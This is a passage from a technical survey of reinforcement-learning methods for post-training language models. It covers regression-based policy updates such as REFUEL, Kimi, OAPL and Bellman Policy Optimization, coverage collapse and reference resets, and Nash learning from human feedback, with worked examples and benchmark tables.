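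REFUEL lets the current policy talk with a user, or a simulated one, and picks a turn h at random. At that turn it samples two responses, y and y′, and continues the conversation separately after each. If R and R′ are the rewards of the two finished conversations, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1\eta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|s_h)}{\pi_t(y|s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'|s_h)}{\pi_t(y'|s_h)}\Big)-(R-R')\Big)^2\Big],$$

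where s_h is the conversation up to that point. R − R′ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values. Least squares predicts the average of a noisy target, so with enough data the regression fits the Q-values without a separate critic. Generating both continuations is easy with text, since a model can resume from any saved conversation.

For conversations of H turns, the guarantee is of order H√(1/T) + H√(C_s·C_y·ε), where C_s measures how well the current policies cover the comparison policy's conversations and C_y measures how well they cover its responses. With H = 5, C_s = C_y = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the second term is 0.5.

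Using differences also weakens the requirement on the policy class. Q-NPG needs features that can fit the Q-values, including their overall level. Suppose every response to a prompt earns a reward of 1 and every feature is 0. The uniform policy is optimal, but a linear fit to the Q-values predicts 0 and has a squared error of 1. REFUEL fits only the differences, which are all 0, so it has no error. Gao and colleagues prove that Q-NPG's condition implies REFUEL's and that the converse is false.

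They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing the user, and GPT-4 compared the results with the original model on 500 test dialogues:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| REBEL, all turns, old histories | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, last turn, new histories | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
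| REFUEL, one iteration | 54.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

REFUEL does worse than the first version of REBEL on the opening turn and better on later turns, as expected from training on the rest of the conversation. It also beats the much larger model at turns 4 and 5, but only by three to four points, and each win rate has a sampling error of about two points. The same simulator played the user in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to people.

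### The Kimi update: the mean reward as baseline

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2025 models Kimi K1.5 and K2 with a simpler variant. It drops the KL part of log Z and keeps the mean reward, which it estimates from a group of responses to the same prompt. The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

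The Kimi update is close to REBEL. Summing REBEL's loss over all pairs in a group is equivalent to subtracting the group average from both the rewards and the log-ratios, while the Kimi update subtracts it only from the rewards.

The omission makes the targets impossible to meet. In the running example with η = 1, the targets are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Multiplying the starting probabilities by the exponentials of these numbers gives 0.573, 0.270 and 0.223, which add up to 1.066 instead of 1. The excess is negligible for small steps but grows quickly with η.

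Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out the compromise that least squares finds. Write z for the ratio π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x). Minimising the loss over all distributions, with a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\log z+c\,z=\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big),$$

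where c ≥ 0 is the one number per prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exact step would have a constant in place of c·z. Here the correction is largest for the responses whose probability rises most. In the example, c is 0.055 and the new probabilities are 0.549, 0.252 and 0.199, so the expected reward is 0.325 instead of 0.336.

The same equation is the optimality condition for maximising

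$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\frac1\eta\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_t)+c\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_t)\Big),$$

with the chi-squared divergence defined as before. The bias therefore acts as an extra penalty on large probability ratios. It is the same mix of divergences as in χPO, except that the Kimi update measures it from the current policy and the rewards determine its strength. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, the strength c/η approaches p(1−p) as η grows, so the penalty remains even when the nominal KL penalty has almost vanished. It restrains the policy most when p is small, since always answering correctly would then mean multiplying the probabilities of correct responses by 1/p.

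Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and 1/η is 0.05 (Xu and colleagues write τ for 1/η). The exact step multiplies the probability of each wrong response by 2 × 10⁻⁸. The leading-order formula for the Kimi update, e^{−p/τ}, gives about 0.14, and solving the equation numerically gives 0.11. For other success rates at the same η, the multipliers are:

| Success rate before the step | Exact step | Kimi update |
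|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Even the cautious update raises the success rate from 10% to 90%, and the exact step is better only when log Z is known. Suppose a group of 16 responses includes a wrong one, and log Z is estimated from the other 15. The wrong response's target log-ratio is −17.3 if one of those 15 is correct and 0 if none is. With the mean reward, the targets are −1.3 and 0. Xu and colleagues' bounds show the same pattern. The partition-function method needs roughly 1/p samples per prompt before its targets become reliable, while the mean-reward method is less sensitive when samples are few.

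The penalty arises because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. A particular response of 1,000 tokens has such a small probability that a network could multiply it by e¹⁸ without violating this constraint. For sampled responses of this length, the constraint matters only because the network changes the probabilities of similar responses together. The formulas also assume an unlimited sample, so how closely a network trained on 16 responses per prompt follows them has to be tested. As expected from the formulas, the smallest log-ratios in the experiments were much less extreme with the mean reward than with the estimated partition function.

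The penalty limits only individual steps, so it gives no lasting protection against an overrated response. Huang and colleagues have since proved that, for log-linear policies, both the Kimi update and REBEL with two responses sampled from the current policy converge when started from a pretrained model.

### Tests on competition mathematics

Xu and colleagues trained two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, averaging over 32 attempts per problem. Apart from the on-policy run, each method took 16 gradient steps on a batch of responses before generating new ones. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and, for the Kimi update, the best setting of η:

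| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| On-policy gradient | 18.5 | – |
| Kimi update | 19.6 | 44.0 |

Versions that estimated the partition function were unstable and could collapse, even with a much smaller η. The Kimi update was also about 4.6 times faster than on-policy training, taking 0.0126 milliseconds per token compared with 0.0569. Nearly all of the saving came from generating responses in larger batches, which reduces the time the hardware sits idle while the longest responses finish. The time spent on weight updates hardly changed. The regression loss helped mainly by tolerating the older data that comes with large batches.

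The two tests contain 60 problems in total, so consistently solving one more problem adds 1.7 points. The lead of nearly 12 points over GRPO on the larger model is hard to attribute to chance, but the lead of 0.05 over GSPO is too small to be meaningful. On the 7-billion-parameter model, changing 1/η from 0.01 to 0.02 moved the 2024 score from 17.6 to 22.5 and the 2025 score from 17.5 to 16.7, which gives an idea of how noisy a single test is.

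The rewards in these runs were −1 and 1, while the theory uses 0 and 1. Doubling the range of the reward is equivalent to doubling η, so a run with 1/η = 0.01 corresponds to 1/η = 0.005 in the formulas.

### Estimating the missing term after all

Other researchers have gone back to estimating log Z. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does so with responses from a fixed reference model and then trains on one new response per prompt. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, adapt this method to old data. In their algorithm, OAPL, the program that generates responses keeps an old copy of the policy for many gradient steps. That copy supplies both the data and the probabilities in the denominator of the log-ratio, so the regression needs no importance weights. The baseline is

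$$\hat V(x)=\frac1{\eta_1}\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{\eta_1 r(x,y_i)},$$

which estimates (log Z)/η when η₁ is the step size of the regression. Ritter and colleagues allow the two to differ, and in their mathematics experiments the difference was large. They searched over η₁ = 1 and 0.2 for the baseline and η = 100 and 1,000 for the regression. At a success rate of 0.1, the true (log Z)/η for η = 100 is 0.98, but the baseline with η₁ = 1 is 0.16 and with η₁ = 0.2 it is 0.11. The mean reward is 0.1. As run, then, OAPL is much closer to the Kimi update than to the exact step from which its derivation starts, and the penalty that Xu and colleagues found probably contributes to its stability.

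The experiments are good evidence that training can work well with old data. On three sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with OAPL did better than one trained with GRPO, averaged over three runs. OAPL renewed its copy of the policy every 50 steps, whereas GRPO's data were at most one step old. Training was still stable with 100 steps between renewals. For code, Ritter and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two rounds of about 400 or more updates each. It matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a public model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 sampled responses instead of 650,000. However, they selected the best of four checkpoints on the test benchmark itself. They also could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so the comparison uses their own lower measurement.

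*KARL* (2026) applies OAPL to an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents, starting from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. Training ran for at most three rounds, each starting from the latest policy and using a large new dataset. The log-ratio leaves out text returned by the search tool, since its probability does not depend on the policy. This is sound when the same query always returns the same documents. When a user replies unpredictably, reweighting whole conversations by their reward would also favor those that went well by chance, which is why REFUEL uses Q-values.

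For long searches, KARL makes a rougher approximation. The agent periodically summarises its history, and training splits the search into segments at each summary. Each segment gets the final reward of the whole search and the baseline of the original question. If the regression fitted every segment exactly, a search with three segments would have three times the intended log-ratio. Long searches therefore get a larger effective step than short ones.

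### Restoring the KL term token by token

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, recover the missing KL divergence without estimating log Z. They start from mirror descent with each token as an action and the advantage as the quantity to maximise. The average advantage is zero, so the log-partition term at each token is exactly the KL divergence from the new next-token distribution to the old one, with the old one first. When the only reward comes at the end, the advantages along a response add up to the final reward minus the mean reward for the prompt. Summing over tokens gives

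$$\sum_{k}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y_k|s_k)}{\pi_t(y_k|s_k)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(\cdot|s_k)\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}(\cdot|s_k)\big)\Big]=\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big),$$

where s_k is the prompt plus the tokens before y_k. The mean reward is therefore the right baseline once the KL terms are back in place. For a single-token response this is easy to check in the running example, where C's log-ratio of 0.736 plus 0.064 is 0.8, its advantage.

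Song and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises the squared error of this equation is the same as the one from token-level mirror descent, with no critic for partial responses. (For longer responses, this generally differs from reweighting whole responses by exp(ηr), because the token-level advantages assume that the old policy writes the rest.)

The algorithm that they run is a long way from this theorem. It replaces the error in the gradient by its value at the start of the step, which removes the pull that would stop the log-ratio at its target. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, approximates each KL divergence by one with only two outcomes (the sampled token and everything else), and restores a clipping rule. What remains is GRPO with a different weight on each token:

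$$\omega=\frac{1.1-\pi_t(y_k|s_k)}{1.1-\pi_\theta(y_k|s_k)}.$$

If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, this weight is 1.01, while GRPO's ratio is 100. If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the weight is 3 and the ratio is 1.8. Like DPPO, the method responds to the absolute change in probability, which may explain its results better than the link to mirror descent does.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Bellman Policy Optimization scored 50.5% on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026, compared with 47.4% for CISPO, another method that caps importance weights, 46.4% for DPPO, 43.5% for GSPO and 39.5% for GRPO. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems. After the final step, Bellman Policy Optimization scored 49.4%, compared with 45.5% for DPPO, the best of the others at that point. Song and colleagues did not test REBEL, OAPL or the Kimi update. On the 2024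 and 2025 problems alone, their method averaged 49.2% and GSPO 42.9%. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with the same model, GSPO and the Kimi update both scored 44.0% on those problems. Bellman Policy Optimization may therefore have an advantage over the Kimi update, but the two sets of runs used different batch sizes and response lengths.

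## Convergence from a pretrained model: coverage and reference resets

PPO, GRPO and the regression methods all start from a pretrained model, but most convergence theorems make little use of this. Many assume a uniform starting policy, which for a language model means random text. Others allow any starting policy, but their bounds depend on the lowest probability the policy gives an optimal response during training. Nobody knows this probability in advance, and it can become tiny even if the starting model is good. The bound for exact natural gradient steps avoids both problems, but nobody can take exact steps with a language model.

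### Response coverage

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model by its response coverage,

$$\mathcal C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal Y^{\star}_x\,|\,x)}\Big],$$

where 𝒴*_x is the set of responses to prompt x with the highest reward. For one prompt, this is the average number of samples it takes to see an optimal response. In the running example the coverage is 10, because the starting policy answers C with probability 0.1. Smaller values are better, and difficult prompts dominate the average. If a model finds the best answer half the time on one prompt and once in 1,000 attempts on another, its coverage is 501.

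Coverage also determines how well the base model can do without further training. If we sample N responses from it and keep the best, the probability of missing every optimal response is at most 𝒞/N. In the running example, 29 samples include C with 95% probability. Huang and colleagues want a similar guarantee for training. They call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the numbers of samples and gradient steps it needs are at most polynomial in the base model's coverage, the complexity of the policy class and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted gap to the best possible reward.

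### How the best response disappears

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE does not have this property, using an example with a single prompt and one parameter per response. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6, so the coverage is 6. The second-best response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3. The remaining probability of 1/2 is spread over at least 1/ε responses with a reward of 0.

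The plain gradient changes each logit by the response's probability times its advantage. The two good responses have almost the same advantage, but the runner-up is twice as likely, so its logit rises about twice as fast at first. Its lead then makes it rise faster still. Each worthless response is so rare that its logit hardly moves. These responses lose probability mainly because the runner-up's softmax weight grows, which also takes probability from the best response.

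For very small ε and small gradient steps, one can follow the process exactly. Let w₁ and w₂ be the probabilities of the best response and the runner-up, each divided by the total probability of the worthless responses. Both 1/w₁ and 1/w₂ then fall at the same speed, so their difference stays at its starting value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. This means that w₁ can never exceed 2/3, and as the worthless responses disappear, the best response disappears with them:

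| Best response | Runner-up | Worthless responses | Expected reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 6 |
| 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 7 |
| 0.054 | 0.860 | 0.086 | 0.914 | 19 |
| 0.0065 | 0.984 | 0.0098 | 0.990 | 154 |
| 0.0007 | 0.998 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 1,503 |

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. The expected reward rises throughout, so the collapse doesn't show in the reward curve. A natural gradient step would multiply the probabilities of the two good responses by nearly the same factor, so the best response would stay about half as likely as the runner-up until the small difference in reward added up over enough steps.

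To get within ε of the optimum and stay there, REINFORCE has to make the best response at least as likely as the runner-up again, starting from a tiny probability and therefore a tiny gradient. For any learning rate α up to 0.2, this takes at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}$$

steps, with a KL penalty of any strength towards the base model. Without a penalty, the lower bound is (2/(315α))·e^{1/(16ε)}. The gradients are exact, so larger batches would not help. Unlike the earlier exponential lower bound for the plain gradient, this one needs no long chain of states.

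The penalty fails because it has to be weak. The policy can stay within ε of the best reward only if β is at most about 2.2ε, or 0.0022 when ε = 0.001. If the best response becomes a million times rarer, the penalty adds only about 0.03 to its advantage, and the gradient still multiplies that advantage by the response's tiny probability.

The theorem matters mainly at high accuracy. With α = 0.2 and a penalty, the lower bound is about 1 step for ε = 0.01, 700 for ε = 0.001 and 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. A policy stuck on the runner-up in this construction also loses only 3ε of reward. Huang and colleagues illustrate a case with a larger loss by lowering the runner-up's reward to 0.8 and the best response's starting probability to 1/16, with 100 worthless responses. REINFORCE with a weak penalty towards the base model then stays near a reward of 0.8 for a long time and needs 7,364 steps to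 reach 0.99, which is slow but far from exponential.

### Resetting the reference

A strong penalty towards the base model would prevent the collapse, but it would also keep the policy close to the base model. Huang and colleagues show that one can keep the strong penalty by moving its anchor. Their template, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), repeats two steps:

1. Make the current policy π_t the new reference. The target is then the mirror descent step, π_t·exp(ηr) divided by its normalising sum Z_t.
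2. Train the next policy to approximate this target, with any suitable algorithm.

If every target is met exactly, the proof takes a few lines. Fix a prompt, let r* be its highest reward, and let p_t be the probability that π_t gives to optimal responses. The update multiplies p_t by exp(ηr*)/Z_t. Since log Z_t equals η times the new policy's expected reward minus a KL divergence,

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{p_t}=\eta r^{\star}-\log Z_t\ \ge\ \eta\,\big(r^{\star}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[r]\big).$$

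The right side is never negative, so coverage never gets worse. Summing over T steps, as in the tabular proof, bounds the gap at the last step by log(1/p₀)/(ηT). The average of this bound over prompts is at most log 𝒞₀/(ηT), where 𝒞₀ is the base model's coverage.

The main theorem allows for errors. If every new policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\text{target}_t\big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{64\,\mathcal C_0\,T^2\,\log(eT)},$$

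then the final gap is at most log(2𝒞₀)/(ηT). On most prompts, every policy along the way also produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model does.

In the running example with η = 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.05 takes log(20)/0.05 ≈ 60 resets, each with a KL error of at most 8.5 × 10⁻⁸. The first target gives B and C probabilities of 0.253 and 0.209, and moving just 0.00014 of probability from C to B would reach this limit. The step itself has a KL divergence of 0.072, about 850,000 times the limit.

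The proof must assume that every error takes probability away from the best responses. It shows that the square root of p_t falls by at most the sum of the square roots of the KL errors so far. Sixty errors of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ each could therefore halve C's probability. The theorem's tolerance is 28 times smaller than 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, mainly because it must also cover the average over many prompts and the convergence rate.

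The guarantee weakens gradually as the KL errors exceed the tolerance. In the example, a more detailed version of the bound gives a gap of 0.06 if each KL error is 10⁻⁶, and 0.27 if it is 10⁻⁴. In the term that causes most of this increase, the error at step t has a weight of 1/(t+1), so early errors add the most. The bound also overestimates the number of resets needed, since seven exact steps bring the true gap below 0.05.

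Larger steps allow a larger error. With η = 5, the example needs 12 resets and the permitted error is 3 × 10⁻⁶. With η = 60, a single subproblem is enough and the permitted error is 0.0016. But that subproblem is ordinary training with a weak penalty (β = 1/60) towards the base model, and plain gradient ascent can lose coverage in that setting. With exact solutions, 60 resets at η = 1 lead to the same final policy. Resets help because they replace the single subproblem with a series of subproblems that have stronger penalties, on which gradient ascent is reliable.

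Huang and colleagues ran this procedure on their modified example with exact gradients and η = 0.78. It reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 gradient steps in total with 100 steps per reset, and after 520 with 10 steps per reset. REINFORCE took 7,364. Solving each subproblem more accurately was therefore slower here, which suggests that the theorem's tolerance is much stricter than necessary.

### What the different algorithms cost

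To count gradient steps and samples, Huang and colleagues assume a log-linear policy over full responses and a reward that is linear in the same d features. Let B be the largest length of a feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector. Leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of B, the sufficient numbers are:

| Algorithm | Step size η | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
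| PPO without clipping | 1/B | 𝒞₀/ε³ | 𝒞₀d/ε³ |
| REBEL, both responses from the current policy | log(2𝒞₀)/(2B) | 𝒞₀/ε³ | 𝒞₀/ε³ |
| Kimi update with the mean reward | of order √ε | 𝒞₀^{5/4}/ε^{7/2} | 𝒞₀^{5/4}d/ε^{7/2} |

The first two rates come from about 1/ε resets, with about 𝒞₀/ε² gradient steps per reset. For 𝒞₀ = 10 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give 80,000 steps each for PPO and REBEL and about 640,000 for the Kimi update.

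PPO in this analysis includes a KL penalty towards the current policy, uses raw rewards and takes many gradient steps on each batch. The penalised objective is not concave, but near the reference it behaves almost as if it were. This depends on bounding both the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference's and the ratio of the target's probabilities to the new policy's. With η = 1/B, the proven bounds are e⁸ ≈ 3,000 and e⁴ ≈ 55, so the constants omitted from the table may be large. If PPO drew a new batch for every gradient step, it would no longer need probability ratios, but it would still need the penalty.

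The Kimi update needs a smaller step size η because its baseline is biased. Huang and colleagues show that its loss is the squared error of the ideal regression plus the average of KL(π_t‖π)²/η². The second term pulls the solution away from the target, but the squared error it causes shrinks as η⁴, so a small η makes it harmless but requires more resets. The advantage of this loss is that it is convex in the parameters. Estimating the partition function from about 1/ε responses per prompt instead allows a larger η. This method needs only order 1/ε³ gradient steps, but order 1/ε⁴ samples.

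REBEL has no such bias, and the number of samples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features, because the exact target has zero loss on every batch. This argument requires noiseless rewards. The original REBEL theorem assumes that the data distribution covers good responses, whereas Huang and colleagues prove that the current policy retains enough of the base model's coverage to serve as that distribution.

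These rates are upper bounds, so a difference of half a power of ε between them is not evidence that the Kimi update is slower in practice. In the earlier tests on competition mathematics, the Kimi update did about as well as GSPO and better than GRPO.

In this theory, a strong KL penalty already limits the probability ratios of log-linear policies, so suitably wide clipping has no effect. For other policy classes, a few responses with huge ratios could dominate a batch. Clipping limits their influence, and the number of samples needed is then of order 𝒞₀/ε³ times the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. This result assumes that the class contains every target and that the optimiser finds a near-optimal solution for each batch. Because of the second assumption, it does not bound the number of gradient steps.

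The clipping range must be wide enough to leave the target unclipped. If rewards lie between −R and R and η = 1/R, the range for the ratio of a full response is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 to e² ≈ 7.4. With a stronger penalty, the range should be narrower. It is an open question whether clipping can preserve coverage without a KL penalty.

### Resets in practice

Developers were resetting the reference before this theory existed. Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), a 2025 recipe for long training runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that this is done because the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training continues, and the updates shrink. Each reset also clears the optimiser's state, such as its momentum. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), standard training with a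 fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

This stall and coverage collapse have different causes. The policy stalls because the penalty stops it from improving once it is as close to the optimum as a fixed reference permits, whereas coverage collapses when the penalty is too weak to keep the best response from disappearing. Resets address both problems, so ProRL's results support resetting but do not show that coverage collapse happens in language models.

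*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to testing the theory. It compares a run that reset the reference at every iteration with one that kept the original reference and used a penalty of β/i in iteration i. With this penalty, both runs had the same optimal policy at each stage if the earlier stages had converged. The shrinking penalty worked better than a constant one, but resets worked better still. Taking more gradient steps per reset also improved the trade-off between KL divergence and a "gold" reward that stands in for the true one.

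Both findings agree with the theory, but the paper explains them differently. It says that resets keep the policy close to the region that the previous iteration found, where the reward model is good. Huang and colleagues assume a correct reward, so their theorem cannot explain this kind of advantage. With a faulty reward model, a policy trained with exact resets would still converge to the response that the reward model overrates.

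Most recipes take between one and four gradient steps per batch. Since the KL penalty does not affect the first step after a reset, resetting after every step gives plain REINFORCE, the algorithm with the exponential lower bound. With two to four steps at a small learning rate, the policy barely moves from the reference, so the penalty stays close to zero. Benefiting from the penalty requires more steps between resets. In the experiment with the modified example, resetting every 10 steps was faster than resetting every 1, 5, 50 or 100. That experiment used a learning rate of 1 and only 102 responses, so the number will not carry over to language models.

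Some successful recipes for reasoning, including Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO (unrelated to the mirror descent method discussed earlier), have no KL penalty. This may work because of the rewards they use. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, every rewarded response is optimal, so the probability of an optimal response to a given prompt equals the expected reward on that prompt. Coverage on that prompt then cannot get worse while its expected reward rises. Coverage can still get worse on some prompts while the average reward over all prompts improves, because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Preference scores are riskier because they are graded, so a common, fairly good answer can crowd out a rare, better one.

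The choice of reference policy also matters for regression losses. The losses used in the Kimi models, REBEL, OAPL and KARL take the log-ratio relative to a current or recently updated policy, while online versions of DPO keep the base model in the denominator. Huang and colleagues expect coverage collapse in online DPO too, because its squared-loss version has the same optimum as the reward with a fixed KL penalty. But their lower bound is for gradient ascent on that penalised reward. It may not apply to online DPO, because training on a different loss can produce different intermediate policies even when the optimum is the same.

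### How far the assumptions reach

The step counts in the table hold only for log-linear policies. Because the reward is required to be linear in the features, every target stays inside the policy class, apart from a constant for each prompt. The main theorem covers any policy class, including neural networks, but one would have to show separately that training meets the theorem's tolerance.

The theory treats a whole response as one action. With η = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the target makes a response at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that is an average increase of at most about 0.1% in each token's probability, which real updates can easily exceed. The theory also doesn't cover tasks with several turns, where the model's actions affect what it sees next.

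Coverage is also an average of reciprocals, so a few very hard prompts can make it very large. Suppose a model finds the best response 10% of the time on 99% of prompts, but only once in a million attempts on the rest. Its coverage is then about 10,000 instead of 10. The number of resets grows only about threefold, since it depends on the logarithm of coverage, but the tolerance for each reset becomes roughly 10,000 times stricter. If the model can never produce an optimal response to some prompt, its coverage is infinite. Huang and colleagues have a version of their theorem for this case that compares the final policy with any policy the base model covers.

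### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, ask what it takes to go beyond what the base model can already produce. In their setting, each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens, from a vocabulary of size k. The model chooses each token with a log-linear policy, and some weight vector of norm 1 scores the correct next token higher than every alternative by at least a margin ξ. The reward is 1 for the complete correct response and 0 otherwise.

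Their algorithm first samples a response from the current policy. If the response is wrong, the algorithm draws more from an equal mixture of the base model and random tokens until one is correct or it reaches a limit. It then raises the log-probability of the correct response, without an importance ratio to correct for where the response came from. This amounts to supervised learning on verified responses, which is a convex problem for log-linear policies, so it avoids the plateaus of the expected reward.

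The cost depends on what they call the likelihood quantile, Q(ε). This is the probability of the correct response on a prompt at the edge of the hardest fraction ε. For an expected error of ε, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\xi^2}\Big(\min\big\{1/Q(\varepsilon),\,k^N\big\}+\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

reward checks, up to logarithms. Unlike response coverage, the quantile ignores the very hardest prompts. If the base model fails completely on 2% of prompts and succeeds at least 10% of the time on the others, an error of 5% is cheap because 1/Q is at most 10. For an error of 1%, the model has to learn some of the prompts on which it fails, and 1/Q can be as large as k^N. With 32 tokens in the vocabulary and responses of 128 tokens, k^N is about 10¹⁹³.

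Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm using only these rewards and the base model can do much better in the worst case. Better pretraining does not easily overcome this limit. In the worst case, any method that learns from fewer than about 1/(ξ²ε) labelled examples leaves Q(ε) no higher than random guessing would. With somewhat more examples, supervised learning alone reduces the error to about ε, leaving little for reinforcement learning to improve.

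With a reward for each correct partial response, the algorithm can guess one token at a time and check it before continuing. It then needs about Nk checks for a response (roughly 4,000 in the example) instead of k^N. This requires a checker that is always right about partial responses. Such a checker is easy to define when there is only one correct response, but much harder to build for an open-ended task.

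In simulations with these values of N and k, four of 32 groups of similar prompts started with a probability of less than 10⁻¹² for the correct response. After 4,000 policy gradient steps with rewards for complete responses only, none of the four had improved. With rewards for partial responses, their average probability of success rose.

The evidence from real models is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers to each. The trained model had a higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but neither model produced any correct answers on the hardest problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the test cannot distinguish problems that are impossible for a model from those it rarely solves.

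Other studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The lower bound does not settle this because it describes the worst case, where training on easier prompts need not help with harder ones. In more favourable problems, it can help. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Bu and colleagues in which training on a curriculum of successive stages needs only polynomially many samples, while training directly on the final task needs exponentially many.

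## Preferences that no single reward explains: policy updates in a two-player game

Every guarantee so far assumes that some reward ranks the responses. A population's preferences may not fit any such reward, even if each person is consistent. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three groups of people and three responses, A, B and C. The first group prefers A to B, the second prefers B to C, and the third prefers C to A. Each group is indifferent about the other two comparisons. If the groups are equally large, a randomly chosen person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability 2/3 each.

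Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward would have to fall by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, which is impossible. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. If the first group grows only slightly, to 34% of the population, and the others shrink to 33% each, A gets the highest reward by a small margin. A policy that maximises this reward always answers A, although people prefer C to A 66.5% of the time.

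### The preference game

One alternative is to look for a policy that no other policy beats. Let P(y ≻ y′|x) be the probability that a person prefers y to y′. The win rate of a policy π against a policy π′ is

$$J(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot|x),\ y'\sim\pi'(\cdot|x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\,|\,x)\big].$$

This defines a game in which each player chooses a policy and tries to win the comparison. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. Because the game treats both players alike, there is an equilibrium in which both use the same policy π*, and π* wins at least half the time against every opponent. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this:

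$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\pi)-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi,\pi').$$

For a single prompt, the gap is twice the amount by which the best response's win rate against π exceeds one half. In the cycle with equal groups, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3. Against the running example's starting policy, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), A, B and C have win rates of 0.517, 0.400 and 0.583, so the policy's gap is 0.167. A policy that always gives the same response has a gap of 0.333, the largest possible in this game.

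When the first group grows to 34%, the equilibrium only moves to (0.33, 0.33, 0.34). Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects the diversity of preferences better than a single response. But each user still gets one randomly drawn response, and a policy conditioned on the user's group would do better.

### Why the last policy circles

The mirror descent step carries over to the game, with each response's win rate against the current policy as its reward:

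$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\,|\,x)\big).$$

For tabular softmax policies this is again a natural policy gradient step, but the reward changes whenever the policy does. In the cycle with η = 6, which is large enough to keep the calculation short, the first step takes the policy from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.74, 0.10, 0.16). Later steps move it around the cycle:

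| Step | A | B | C | Gap of this policy | Gap of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.266 | 0.120 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.298 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.318 | 0.026 |

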